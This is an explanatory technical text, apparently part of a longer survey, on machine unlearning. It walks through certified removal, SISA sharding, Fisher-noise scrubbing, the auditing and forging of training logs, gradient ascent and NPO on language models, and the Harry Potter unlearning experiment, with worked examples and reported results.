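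The errors add up over successive deletions. The company keeps a running total of the error bounds and retrains the model when the total exceeds what the noise can hide. More noise or a stronger penalty allows more deletions between retrainings but lowers accuracy.

| Task | What the Newton step updates | Removal | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling handwritten 3s from 8s | Whole model (linear) | 0.04 s | 15.6 s |
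| Classifying scenes (LSUN) | Last layer, on a public network | 0.48 s | 124 s |
| Judging film reviews (SST) | Last layer, on a public language model | 0.07 s | 61.5 s |
| Reading house numbers (SVHN) | Last layer, on a differentially private network | 0.27 s | 1.5 h |

Supporting more than 10,000 deletions lowered scene classification accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. The guarantee doesn't cover the underlying network, which was trained on a billion Instagram images, because Guo and colleagues assume that public data never needs removal. That assumption excludes the case of the woman in the newspaper article, since the public data used to train a language model would have included the report of her bankruptcy. The house-number experiment avoids the assumption by training the underlying network with differential privacy. At ε of about 0.1, accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 22.7% for a network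 trained end to end with differential privacy.

### A cheaper update for linear models

The Newton step takes a lot of computation when a model has many parameters, because the Hessian has an entry for every pair of them. In *Approximate Data Deletion from Machine Learning Models*, Izzo, Smart and colleagues (2020) looked for a method whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. They used the fact that in linear regression, one can compute what the retrained model would predict for a deleted record without retraining. In the example of 2, 4 and 9, the model's prediction for 9 is too low by 4, and each number has a weight of one third in the mean, so the retrained prediction is 9 − 4/(1 − 1/3) = 3. Their method, the *projective residual update*, then moves the parameters until the model makes these predictions for the deleted records.

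This method finds the right answer when the model has one parameter. With 1,500 parameters and 100 deleted records, it can correct the model only in the directions spanned by those records, and most of the needed change may be in other directions. Izzo and colleagues compared it with the *influence method*, a Newton step that uses the curvature of the full dataset, including the records to be deleted. In the example, the influence method gives 5 − 4/3 ≈ 3.67, while the right answer is 3.

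The *feature injection test* measures how much of the deleted records' influence a deletion method fails to remove. The tester adds an artificial feature that is present only in the records to be deleted and predicts their label perfectly. The model learns to rely on this feature, while a model retrained without those records would give it a weight of zero. The result is the share of the feature's weight that remains after deletion.

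| What remains after deleting 100 of 15,000 synthetic records | Influence method | Projective update |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the retrained model, ordinary records | 14% | 88% |
| Distance to the retrained model, extreme outliers | 99% | 88% |
| Weight of the injected feature, least sparse data | 76% | 72% |
| Weight of the injected feature, sparsest data | 98% | 0% |

On ordinary records, the influence method came much closer than the other method to the retrained parameters, but on the sparsest data it left the injected feature almost untouched. The two methods differed in the same way on 2,100 Yelp reviews. An updated model can therefore be close to the retrained model and still retain nearly all of the specific information a person wanted deleted.

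The projective update was over 3,000 times faster than retraining for deleting one record from a model with 3,000 parameters. It is no longer faster than the influence method for larger groups of records, and it handles only one batch of deletions. Izzo and colleagues expect accuracy to decay as more requests arrive. They suggest applying the method to the last layer of a deep network, which leaves the other layers unchanged.

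### Why a network loses the guarantee

Guo and colleagues' proof requires a *convex* loss, one shaped like a single bowl. A neural network's loss has many valleys, and a single training record can change which valley the model ends up in.

This can happen with a single parameter. Let the loss on the retained records be $(w^2-1)^2+0.1w$, which has valleys near +1 and −1, and let the record to delete add $0.15(w-1)^2$. Training descends from $w=0$. With the record, the slope at 0 is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, so $w$ moves right and settles at 0.99. Without it, the slope is +0.1, so retraining moves left and settles at −1.01. A Newton step from 0.99 barely changes $w$, because the retained loss has a valley nearby. The remaining slope is almost zero, so the model would score very well on the check that works for linear models, even though retraining would have reached the other valley.

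The curvature can also be negative, as it is between the two valleys, and a Newton step from such a point moves toward a peak. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a 2024 fix that adds a constant to the curvature to make it positive. This keeps the step stable, but in the example above it would still leave the model at 0.99.

Other researchers have developed certificates for non-convex losses, but the conditions are hard to meet. According to *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025), several earlier methods need to know how sharply the slope of the loss can change in order to set the noise, and this is hard to compute for a modern network. The paper proposes a series of noisy update steps instead. Having many parameters causes problems even for convex models. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) reports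 that one Newton step in a model with very many parameters needs so much noise that the noise damages what the model should keep, while two steps need far less. The survey *SoK* (May 2026) still called non-convexity a key barrier. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (July 2026) again uses a linear model with a penalty on large weights as its working example.

### Scrubbing a network with noise

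Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, worked on deep networks directly. In their definition, an attacker may run any computation on the weights, and forgetting is complete if the results have the same distribution as for a network that never saw the forget set. They measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, whereas ε limits that ratio for every outcome. Enough random noise in the weights would bring the divergence to zero and leave a useless network. They therefore look for a procedure $S$ that minimises

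$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{retain}}(S(w))\big]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}$$

where the first term is the loss on the retain set after scrubbing and $\lambda$ sets how much forgetting matters.

Golatkar and colleagues' main method adds random noise to the network's weights, with the most noise where it does the least harm. For each weight, a program estimates the *Fisher information*, which measures how strongly a small change in that weight affects the network's predictions on the retained images. The program then adds noise in proportion to $F^{-1/4}$, where $F$ is that estimate, so a weight with 10,000 times the Fisher information of another gets a tenth of the noise. Weights that mattered mainly for the forgotten images get the most. In theory a Newton step comes first, but they dropped it because the curvature approximation they could feasibly compute was too crude for a full step.

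They trained small networks on ten celebrities' faces and tried to remove 100 images of one person:

| Method | Error on forgotten images | Error on retained images | Error on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0% | 0% | 10.2% |
| Retrained network | 15.3% | 0% | 10.3% |
| Further training on the retained images | 0% | 0% | 10.2% |
| Gradient ascent (raising the loss on the forget set) | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
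| Random labels for the forgotten images | 6.0% | 0.1% | 12.0% |
| Deleting the person from the output layer | 100% | 6.5% | 18.2% |
| Fisher noise | 8.0% | 4.8% | 14.5% |

The retrained network still recognises most of the forgotten photos because it was trained on others of the same person, so an error of 100% is far too high. Fisher noise brings the error about halfway to the retrained network's value and makes the network noticeably worse at everything else. On 100 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Fisher noise came closer, with an error of 23.3% against 19.3% for retraining, but accuracy on new images again fell by about five points.

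When the task was to forget every image of one person, gradient ascent, deletion from the output layer and Fisher noise all matched the retrained network's 100% error on those images. Golatkar and colleagues then trained each network on the forgotten images again and measured how quickly it relearned them. Networks relearned the images quickly after gradient ascent and the other simple methods, which suggests that much of the information had stayed in the weights. Relearning took longer after Fisher noise, closer to the time for a network that had never seen the images. Training on random labels also pushed the network toward evenly spread guesses on the forgotten images. A retrained network wouldn't guess this way, so the images became easier to pick out. Golatkar and colleagues call this the Streisand effect.

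Their method also gives an upper bound on the information left in the weights. The bound was about 3,300 nats for the 100 face images and about 458,000 for a whole CIFAR-10 class. A yes-or-no answer, such as whether a particular photo was in the training data, carries at most 0.69 nats, so these bounds rule out very little. The case for Fisher noise depends on the measured errors and relearning times, from three training runs each.

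### SISA and the price of exactness

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, considered any guarantee with ε above zero too weak, because the deleted record may still have some influence. Their method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), retrains for real but limits how much there is to retrain. It divides the data much as the subset method for k-means does:

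1. Split the training data into *shards* and train a separate network on each, with no exchange between them.
2. Split each shard into *slices*. Train on the first slice, save a checkpoint (a copy of the parameters), continue on the first two slices together, save again, and so on.
3. To answer a query, run all the networks and take a majority vote, or average their confidence in each answer.

Suppose 100,000 records are split into 20 shards of 50 slices each, and Ann's record is in slice 30 of shard 7. The company loads that shard's checkpoint from just before slice 30 and repeats the rest of the shard's training without her record. The other 19 networks were not trained on her record, so they need no retraining. Slicing speeds up an average deletion by at most 1.5 times, because the stages it skips are the early ones, which use the least data.

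Most of the saving comes from the shards, and it shrinks quickly. If a company with $S$ shards handles $K$ requests together, it must retrain on roughly this share of the data:

$$1-\Big(1-\frac{1}{S}\Big)^{K}$$

With 20 shards, one request affects 5% of the data, eight affect 34% and sixty affect 95%. In the experiments, using 20 shards and 50 slices made retraining 4.63 times faster for eight requests on shopping records and 2.45 times faster for 18 requests on house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

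Results were much worse on ImageNet, which has over a million photos in 1,000 categories. The speed-up for 39 requests was 1.36 times, and top-five accuracy, the share of photos whose correct label is among the network's five best guesses, fell by 19.45 percentage points. With 20 shards, each network has only about 64 photos per category. Starting from a network already trained on public images helped a great deal. On a smaller task with ten shards, top-five accuracy then fell by less than one point, although the public images again cannot be deleted.

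Storage grows with the number of slices, and 20 shards of 50 slices require 1,000 checkpoints. For a language model with seven billion parameters at two bytes each, the checkpoints take up 14 terabytes, which a large company could afford to store. Running 20 models for every answer would be harder to justify when each was trained on only a twentieth of the text. And if the forget set is a body of knowledge spread over thousands of documents, every shard probably contains some of it, so the company would have to retrain all 20 models.

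As with the k-means subsets, the guarantee holds only if people choose what to delete without reacting to the released models. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) draws the shards independently to extend the guarantee to people who do react. Researchers still build on SISA for image classifiers. For example, *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) uses it to remove whole categories.

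### What an auditor can check

A company that promises to retrain a shard might not do it. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that neither the final model nor a complete training log would reveal this. Networks usually train on small batches, and each step depends only on the batch's average correction. In the model that learns a mean, the batches {1, 9} and {4, 6} have the same average, so they move $w$ by the same amount. If Ann's record is the 9, the company can write {4, 6} in the log instead of {1, 9}. An auditor who repeats the step gets the recorded result, even though the company hasn't changed the model.

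Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*. Exact matches are rare in a real network, but an auditor has to tolerate small differences because computers round differently. The company can draw random batches without Ann's record until one gives an update within that tolerance. Thudi and colleagues report that this worked on standard models and datasets. Similar logs had been proposed as protection against model theft. A thief with only the final weights would have to invent an entire training history, but the company has a real one and needs to change only the steps that used Ann's record.

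They conclude that this invalidates approximate unlearning as researchers had defined it, since the original model could already pass for one that never saw Ann's record. The argument works against any definition that judges one finished model by its parameters. It seems weaker against the (ε, δ) condition, which compares how often a fixed training procedure produces each model, because a company that handpicks batches to imitate Ann's record is running a different procedure. Thudi and colleagues accept that certified methods give rigorous guarantees, but they want proof that the company ran the certified algorithm. They suggest verifiable computation, which lets outsiders check that a program ran as claimed.

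A researcher testing a new unlearning method has no reason to forge the result, and she can check it by training a reference model without the forget set and comparing the two. Benchmarks standardise this comparison and are good at exposing failures. If a network relearns the forgotten images almost at once, or still relies on the injected feature, the method hasn't removed them. A good score is harder to interpret, because another test may find what the first one missed, as the relearning test did with gradient ascent. Interpreting a score also requires a retrained model as the target. An error of 8% on the forgotten faces would mean little if we didn't know that retraining gives 15.3%. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) proposes replacing that reference with a statistical condition on the model's outputs, arguing that definitions based on a retrained model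 are generally not auditable.

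## Gradient ascent on text and the losses that stabilise it

Training lowers a model's loss on each text, so an obvious way to unlearn a text is to raise the loss on it, a method called gradient ascent. When Golatkar and colleagues tried this on 100 photos of one person's face, the network's error on them stayed at zero. A language model can lose a memorised passage after about ten steps of gradient ascent, but continuing soon ruins the model's other abilities. Much of the later research has therefore tried to stabilise the method.

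### Unlearning memorised passages

In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) tried gradient ascent on GPT-Neo, open language models with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. GPT-Neo was trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection that includes books, computer code, patents, court opinions and emails from the energy company Enron. The passages to forget came from a public challenge in extracting training data, which supplied 15,000 passages of 200 tokens each that were fairly easy to extract from a model. In the main experiment, they drew 32 passages at random and raised the loss on all 32 together, a method that needs no other text. They averaged the results over five such draws.

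They used two scores to decide when to stop. For *memorization accuracy* (MA), a program runs the original passage through the model and counts how often the model's most probable next token is the real one:

$$\text{MA}(x)=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max p(\cdot\mid x_{<t})=x_t\big]$$

For *extraction likelihood* (EL), the program cuts the passage at one point after another and has the model continue from each cut. It then computes what share of the $n$-token strings in the continuation also occur in the real remainder, and averages over the cuts:

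$$\text{EL}_n(x)=\frac{1}{T-n}\sum_{t=1}^{T-n}\text{Overlap}_n\big(f(x_{<t}),\,x_{\ge t}\big)$$

Jang and colleagues set $n$ to 10. For a simpler example with $n=2$ and words instead of tokens, suppose the real remainder is "her bankrupt in March 2009" and the model writes "her bankrupt in May 2009". Two of the four word pairs in the output also occur in the original, so the overlap is 0.5. MA tends to be higher than EL because the model sees the correct text again after every mistake, whereas in a free continuation one wrong token can make the rest of the output diverge from the original.

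A passage counts as forgotten once each score is no higher than its average for text the model never saw. Jang and colleagues computed those averages from 10,000 passages that the Pile's creators had held back from training. For a group of passages, they compared the group's average scores with the same averages.

| | 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EL before → after | 30.9% → 1.0% | 67.6% → 1.9% | 70.4% → 1.6% |
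| EL threshold | 4.99% | 5.68% | 5.53% |
| MA before → after | 77.4% → 27.4% | 92.2% → 30.4% | 93.4% → 31.0% |
| MA threshold | 29.94% | 33.27% | 34.02% |
| Accuracy on nine benchmarks | 43.4% → 39.9% | 49.8% → 49.7% | 52.3% → 51.9% |
| Score on four dialogue tasks | 9.4 → 2.6 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 11.5 → 11.1 |
| Passes through the 32 passages | 17.2 | 13.8 | 10.8 |

The largest model forgot fastest and lost the least performance. Each batch held all 32 passages, so each pass was a single update, and about 11 updates were enough. Jang and colleagues estimate that this takes 3.5 million times less computation than retraining. They also tested a method that does not change the weights but mixes random guessing into the model's choice of tokens. It brought EL to zero, but the largest model's dialogue score fell to 6.9.

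Individual scores rose and fell much more than the averages. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 57.4% to 67.5% in the most extreme case. The effect also depended on the text being forgotten. Ten passes over eight Enron emails lowered the model's average benchmark accuracy by 0.4 points, while ten passes over eight patent passages lowered it by 4.5. With court opinions, EL was still 12.1% after ten passes, about twice the threshold. Retraining without a few dozen passages from the 825 gigabytes of training data would be unlikely to change the Lambada score by ten points, so even the improvements suggest that ascent does much more than remove the passages' influence.

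Forgetting 128 passages at once substantially damaged all three models. When Jang and colleagues split the same 128 into four groups of 32 and unlearned them one group at a time, average benchmark accuracy barely fell. Earlier groups stayed forgotten, and later groups took much less training than the first. Sequential unlearning would therefore suit a company whose deletion requests arrive over time. Jang and colleagues take the faster forgetting as a hint that unlearning generalises. It could also mean that the first rounds had weakened the model's recall of memorised text in general, including text nobody had asked to have removed.

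The stopping rule can require more forgetting than retraining would produce. One of the passages was a publisher's page listing the addresses of HarperCollins offices. Given the first half, the model originally reproduced the whole second half. After unlearning, it reproduced about 3% and generated lines such as "Level one: Just right. Level two: Great." A model retrained without this one copy would probably still produce the addresses, since the same page appears in many of the publisher's books. The rule is also looser than retraining in one respect, because it sets only an upper limit on both scores. A model that has become unusually bad at the passage passes, although membership inference could then identify the passage. Like ROUGE-L, both scores compare wording and don't test whether the model can still give the facts in other words.

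### Why ascent does not stop by itself

Ordinary training lowers the loss on each token, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the right token. This loss can't go below zero, so once $p$ is near 1 there is almost nothing left to gain. Gradient ascent raises the same loss, which has no upper limit. The loss is 23 when $p$ is $10^{-10}$ and 230 when $p$ is $10^{-100}$.

A model that assigns equal probability to 50,000 tokens has an average loss of 10.8 per token and a perplexity of 50,000, since perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss. To raise the loss further, gradient ascent has to make the model confident in wrong tokens, which it can do by distorting weights that the model also uses for every other text. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites an experiment in which plain ascent drove the perplexity of OPT-2.7B, an open model from Meta, to around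 $10^{71}$, which corresponds to a loss of about 163 per token.

The size of each step makes this worse. A language model's last layer gives every token a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The slope of $\log p$ with respect to a token's own score is

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z}=1-p$$

The gradient on a token's score has magnitude $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. It shrinks towards zero as ordinary training raises $p$, but grows towards its maximum as ascent lowers $p$. The magnitude is 0.5 for a token with a probability of 50% and 0.99 for one at 1%, so ascent applies about twice as large a gradient to the token that the model has already unlearned.

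Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result *catastrophic collapse*. For a simple classifier, they prove that ascent moves the parameters away from their starting point at a constant speed for as long as it runs. In their language-model tests, the model's general ability quickly dropped to zero and it began to write gibberish. Its resemblance to a retrained model improved briefly, then worsened, because a retrained model doesn't write gibberish. Early stopping, as in Jang and colleagues' experiments, can halt the ascent before this decline, but Zhang and colleagues found that the right time to stop varied from case to case with no clear pattern.

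### Aiming for a measured gap

Another way to make forgetting stop is to set a target for it. *KGA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, ACL 2023) did this for text with a method called *knowledge gap alignment*. The method uses two helper models, one trained on the forget set and the other on new data that resembles the original training data but was not part of it.

The original model never saw the new data, and the second helper did. The difference between their predictions on the new data therefore shows how far apart a model that has seen a text and one that hasn't usually are. KGA trains the target model until its predictions on the forget set differ from the first helper's by the same amount:

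$$\min_{A}\ \Big|\,\text{KL}_{\text{forget}}(A,\,A_{\text{forget}})-\text{KL}_{\text{new}}(A_{\text{original}},\,A_{\text{new}})\,\Big|$$

Here $A$ is the model being unlearned, and the subscripts on KL indicate the data used to compare the two models. If the gap on new data is 0.8 and the gap on the forget set starts at 0.2, training widens the forget-set gap to 0.8, beyond which widening it doesn't reduce the loss. A second term keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original's.

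The tests covered sorting legal provisions, translating German into English and writing replies in a conversation. The original translation model scored 47.2 on the sentences to be forgotten, measured by BLEU, which compares output with a reference translation by their overlap. KGA lowered that score to 29.4, close to the retrained model's 31.5, while the score on new sentences fell only from 29.0 to 28.4. A rival method that pushed the model toward random output on the forget set reduced its score there to zero. In another trial, the forget set was every example with the word "sister" in the English translation. The retrained model translated "Schwester" as "Nurse", another meaning of the German word, and the KGA model translated it as "Girl".

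The gap is a single number, however, so a model can be the right distance from the helper without resembling a retrained model. Retraining lowered the scores of forgotten sentences that the original had translated badly, but KGA raised them, because it moves all forgotten text toward the same typical gap. The largest model tested had 251 million parameters. For a model with billions, training and running two helpers for each deletion would be a considerable burden. Many researchers working on larger models kept gradient ascent and added a second loss to it.

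### Adding a second loss

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) described several of these combinations in *TOFU* and tested them on the paper's benchmark of invented authors. Here $L_F$ is the average loss on the forget set and $L_R$ is the average loss on the retain set. The table also includes negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed a few months later.

| Method | Quantity to minimise | What it needs besides the forget set |
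|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | $-L_F$ | Nothing |
| Gradient difference | $-L_F+L_R$ | Retain texts |
| KL penalty | $-L_F+K_R$ | Retain texts and the original model's predictions on them |
| "I don't know" training | $L_{\text{idk}}+L_R$ | Retain texts, questions about the forget set and a list of refusals |
| NPO | $\frac{2}{\beta}\,\text{mean}\log(1+r^{\beta})$ | The original probability of each forget text; usually retain texts too |

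Maini and colleagues sampled one retain text for each forget text, instead of using the whole retain set, to save computation. Their benchmark supplies the exact retain set, but they point out that finding a suitable one in practice would be a separate problem.

The KL penalty is

$$K_R=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{s\in R}\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{i=2}^{|s|}\text{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid s_{<i})\,\Vert\,p(\cdot\mid s_{<i})\big)$$

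where $R$ is the retain set, $p_0$ the original model's prediction and $p$ the current one. It treats retain texts differently from gradient difference. Suppose a retain text continues "in March", and the original model gives "March" a probability of 0.6 and "April" 0.3. Gradient difference rewards the model for raising "March" above 0.6. The KL penalty is zero as long as all the probabilities stay where they were, so it preserves the model's uncertainty as well as its best guess.

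Both methods still contain $-L_F$, which has no lower limit. A working model with a forget loss of 3 and a retain loss of 1 has a gradient difference loss of −3 + 1 = −2, while a wrecked model with losses of 100 and 10 has −100 + 10 = −90. Training minimises this loss, so it favours the wrecked model. The retain term slows the damage and may prevent it for a few passes through the data, but if training can keep raising the forget loss, the forget loss eventually outweighs the retain term.

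"I don't know" training avoids the problem by not using gradient ascent. The developer replaces each answer in the forget set with one of 100 versions of "I do not know the answer" and trains the model on the new answers. Maini and colleagues call this preference optimization, although it uses the usual next-token prediction loss. Both terms of the loss have a minimum. However, the method teaches the model to refuse, and nothing in the loss directly lowers the probability of the old answer.

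In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to say "I don't know" still hold the original answers. The score they used for how much of those answers a model retains rose after this training in every setting they tried. In Meta's Llama-2-7B, for instance, it rose from 0.77 to 0.84 when the forget set was 5% of the data. Zhang and colleagues observed the opposite fault in such models' responses, which claimed ignorance even on common-sense questions.

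### A push that fades

NPO keeps ascent's direction and reduces its force as forgetting succeeds. Zhang and colleagues derived it from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, one of which people preferred. DPO raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the original model and lowers the other's:

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(\beta\log r_{\text{preferred}}-\beta\log r_{\text{rejected}}\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

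Each $r$ is the answer's current probability divided by its original probability, and β is a positive constant. In unlearning there is a text to reject and usually nothing to prefer, so Zhang and colleagues drop the preferred answer and double the loss. For one forget text this gives

$$\ell_{\text{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma(-\beta\log r)=\frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1+r^{\beta}\big)$$

This loss can't fall below zero, and it approaches zero as $r$ does. To see how hard it pushes, differentiate it with respect to $\log r$:

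$$\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{NPO}}}{\partial \log r}=\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\beta r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}=\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}$$

The original probability is fixed, so any change in $\log r$ is a change in the log probability of the text. NPO's gradient is therefore the gradient of ascent multiplied by the weight $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. With β = 0.1, which *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) still uses, the weight is 1 at the start, where $r=1$, 0.54 when $r$ has fallen to $e^{-10}$, and about 0.013 at $e^{-50}$. As β approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 and NPO becomes ascent.

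Suppose that each step at full weight lowers the log probability of a text by 1. Following the weight as it shrinks gives roughly these totals:

| Steps | Drop under ascent | Drop under NPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 100 | 100 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 53 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 76 |

Zhang and colleagues prove the same pattern for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. Under certain conditions, its parameters move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps with ascent, but in proportion to the logarithm of that number with NPO. Like ascent, NPO has no natural stopping point, since its loss keeps falling until the text has a probability of zero. But the probability falls so slowly with NPO that the exact stopping time matters much less.

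### How NPO compared with ascent

Zhang and colleagues first tested the methods on a small artificial classification task, with 200 examples to forget and 1,000 to retain. Over 2,000 steps, gradient ascent moved the model's predictions on the retained examples further and further from those of a retrained model, even with a retain loss. With NPO plus a retain loss, the difference rose slowly and levelled off.

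For their language experiments, Zhang and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-chat and TOFU, with ten passes through the forget set and five runs of each method. TOFU measures forgetting by the p-value of a statistical test comparing the unlearned model with a retrained one, and they counted a value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. When the model had to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent peaked after the sixth update and then collapsed. At 5%, only methods based on NPO got above 0.05, and at 10% only NPO with a retain loss did so while keeping most of the model's general ability. They also got above 0.05 with forget sets of 50% and 90% by giving the retain loss more weight.

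Zhang and colleagues mainly compare the methods at the point where each one's forgetting score peaked. A company couldn't find that point without a retrained model, but the choice favours gradient ascent, whose peak was brief, and ascent still did worse. More surprisingly, the retain loss improved forgetting as well as general ability, up to about twice the weight of the NPO loss. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves the usual form of an answer while NPO removes the particular facts. The model then gives fluent answers with the wrong details, much like a model that had never read about the author. This is harmless when the author is invented, but a confident false account of a real person's finances could be worse than the true one.

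### Arguments over the weight

At the first step, $r$ is 1 for every text, so NPO weights all texts equally and behaves exactly like ascent. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) trace two faults to this comparison with the original model. The weighting does little to slow the ascent early on, and NPO pushes for a similar drop on every text, even though weakly memorised texts need much less forgetting than strongly memorised ones. On TOFU, they found that strongly memorised answers stayed further from a retrained model's under NPO than under their own variant, SimNPO.

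SimNPO leaves out the original model and corrects for length. In its usual form, the weight for a text of $m$ tokens with current probability $p$ is

$$\frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{2p^{\beta/m}}{1+p^{\beta/m}}$$

where $p^{1/m}$ is a kind of average probability per token. With β = 1, and before dividing by $m$, a text whose tokens average 0.9 gets a weight of 0.95, and one whose tokens average 0.1 gets 0.18. NPO would start both at 1.

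Text length affects when NPO stops unlearning, because $r$ is computed over the whole text. For a 200-token passage, $r=e^{-50}$ means that the loss has risen by only 0.25 per token. If the drop is spread evenly, a token that had a probability of 0.90 still has 0.70, so the model can still recite the passage even though NPO's gradient is close to zero. In a 20-token answer, the same $r$, also spread evenly, lowers that probability to 0.07. A single value of β can therefore make NPO stop too early on an article and rather late on a short answer.

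Because SimNPO's forget loss leaves out the original model, nothing in it limits how far the model being trained drifts, according to *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025). In that paper's tests, general ability fell sharply even with a retain loss. The paper and Fan and colleagues' work propose competing methods, so neither result is neutral.

Wang and colleagues looked at what individual updates do. At each step they computed

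$$e=\nabla R(D)\cdot\nabla L_{\text{unlearn}}$$

where $R(D)$ is the loss on some set of texts $D$ and $L_{\text{unlearn}}$ is the loss that the method minimises. If $e$ is negative, the update raises the loss on $D$. That is the aim for the forget set, and it means damage for any other text. With plain ascent on Llama-2-7B, the two values fell together, and the damage to other text was about as large as the forgetting, or larger. Most of it happened between steps 20 and 40 of about 60.

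NPO did far less damage. Wang and colleagues found that its weight, besides slowing unlearning, tends to be larger for texts whose removal hardly affects anything else. But those texts often contribute little to forgetting, and in the middle of its range the weight was sometimes larger for texts whose removal did a lot of harm. Applying the same formula to each token separately worked better. *CALIBURN* (2026) similarly criticises NPO and SimNPO for weighting whole texts, which gives a name and the word "the" in the same text equal weight.

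Wang and colleagues' simplest proposal is gradient ascent with each token's push multiplied by $p^\alpha$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. With α = 1, the push on a token's score becomes $p(1-p)$ instead of $1-p$. That is 0.25 for a token at 50% and about 0.01 for one at 1%, so the updates concentrate on text the model still remembers. In their experiments, they set α to 5 or 7. They recommend this method as the default because it has only one setting to tune. They also recommend adding a KL penalty, which protected other text better than gradient difference did. None of the losses they studied preserved general ability without such a term.

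Wang and colleagues' results also qualify the earlier ones for NPO. When the model had to forget 5% of TOFU's authors, their NPO runs stayed far below the 0.05 threshold. Zhang and colleagues had exceeded it with a different β, a KL penalty instead of the retain loss, and half as many passes through the data. In Llama-2-7B, NPO still came closer to the retrained model than any of the new losses, which removed more of the answers. Wang and colleagues consider their own losses more practical there because they preserved more of the model's general ability. The paper leaves open whether unlearning should erase as much of the forget set as possible or aim to match a retrained model.

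## The Harry Potter experiment

Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of the forget text but don't specify what the model should write instead. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) estimated what a model that had never read the Harry Potter novels would write at each point in the text, and trained Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat to write that.

Eldan and Russinovich, who worked at Microsoft, had no access to Llama-2's training data and relied on reports that it included Books3, a collection that contained the novels. They also couldn't retrain the model for comparison, because Meta had spent over 184,000 GPU-hours on the original training. Their forget set combined the text of the novels (2.1 million tokens) with a million tokens of synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries about them.

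### Why they rejected gradient ascent

Most of the words in a novel have little to do with that novel. Eldan and Russinovich give the example of a sentence in which Harry Potter walks up to someone and says "Hello. My name is". The next word is "Harry", which any reader of English could predict from the sentence. Raising the loss on that word would damage the model's understanding of "my name is" without removing its knowledge of the books.

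Ascent also has trouble with words that do depend on the books. After "Harry Potter's two best friends are", the target model gives almost all the probability to "Ron" and "Hermione", say 0.60 and 0.38. If ascent lowers "Ron" to 0.10 and the other words keep their proportions, "Hermione" rises to about 0.86, so the model still gives a correct answer. Ascent starts slowly when the model is nearly certain of one word, because the gradient on that word's score is only $1-p$, where $p$ is the word's probability.

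Eldan and Russinovich say that gradient ascent gave unpromising results in their setting, but they publish no figures. They acknowledge that it had worked for Jang and colleagues, whose main forget sets held 32 passages of 200 tokens. The Harry Potter forget set was almost 500 times larger.

### The reinforced model

Training a model to know the books better is easy, and the resulting model shows which words depend on them. Eldan and Russinovich trained the target model on the forget set three more times to produce a *reinforced model*. This model writes about Harry Potter with hardly any prompting. For example, it completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione, although the prompt doesn't mention the series.

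A word whose score rises during this extra training is probably specific to the books. The method therefore lowers that word's score in the target model:

$$v_{\text{generic}}=v_{\text{baseline}}-\alpha\,\text{ReLU}\big(v_{\text{reinforced}}-v_{\text{baseline}}\big)$$

Each $v$ is a model's list of pre-softmax scores for all possible next tokens. The baseline is the target model, $\alpha$ is a positive constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

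Suppose the sentence is "He had a scar on his forehead. His name was", and $\alpha$ is 2:

| | Harry | John | Sam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model's score | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Reinforced model's score | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Increase | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Generic score | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Probability before | 84% | 11% | 4% |
| Probability after | 1% | 72% | 27% |

"John" is now the highest-scoring name. If the extra training had instead lowered the score of "Sam" from 1 to 0, the formula without ReLU would have raised it to 1 + 2 = 3, above "John". With ReLU, its score stays at 1.

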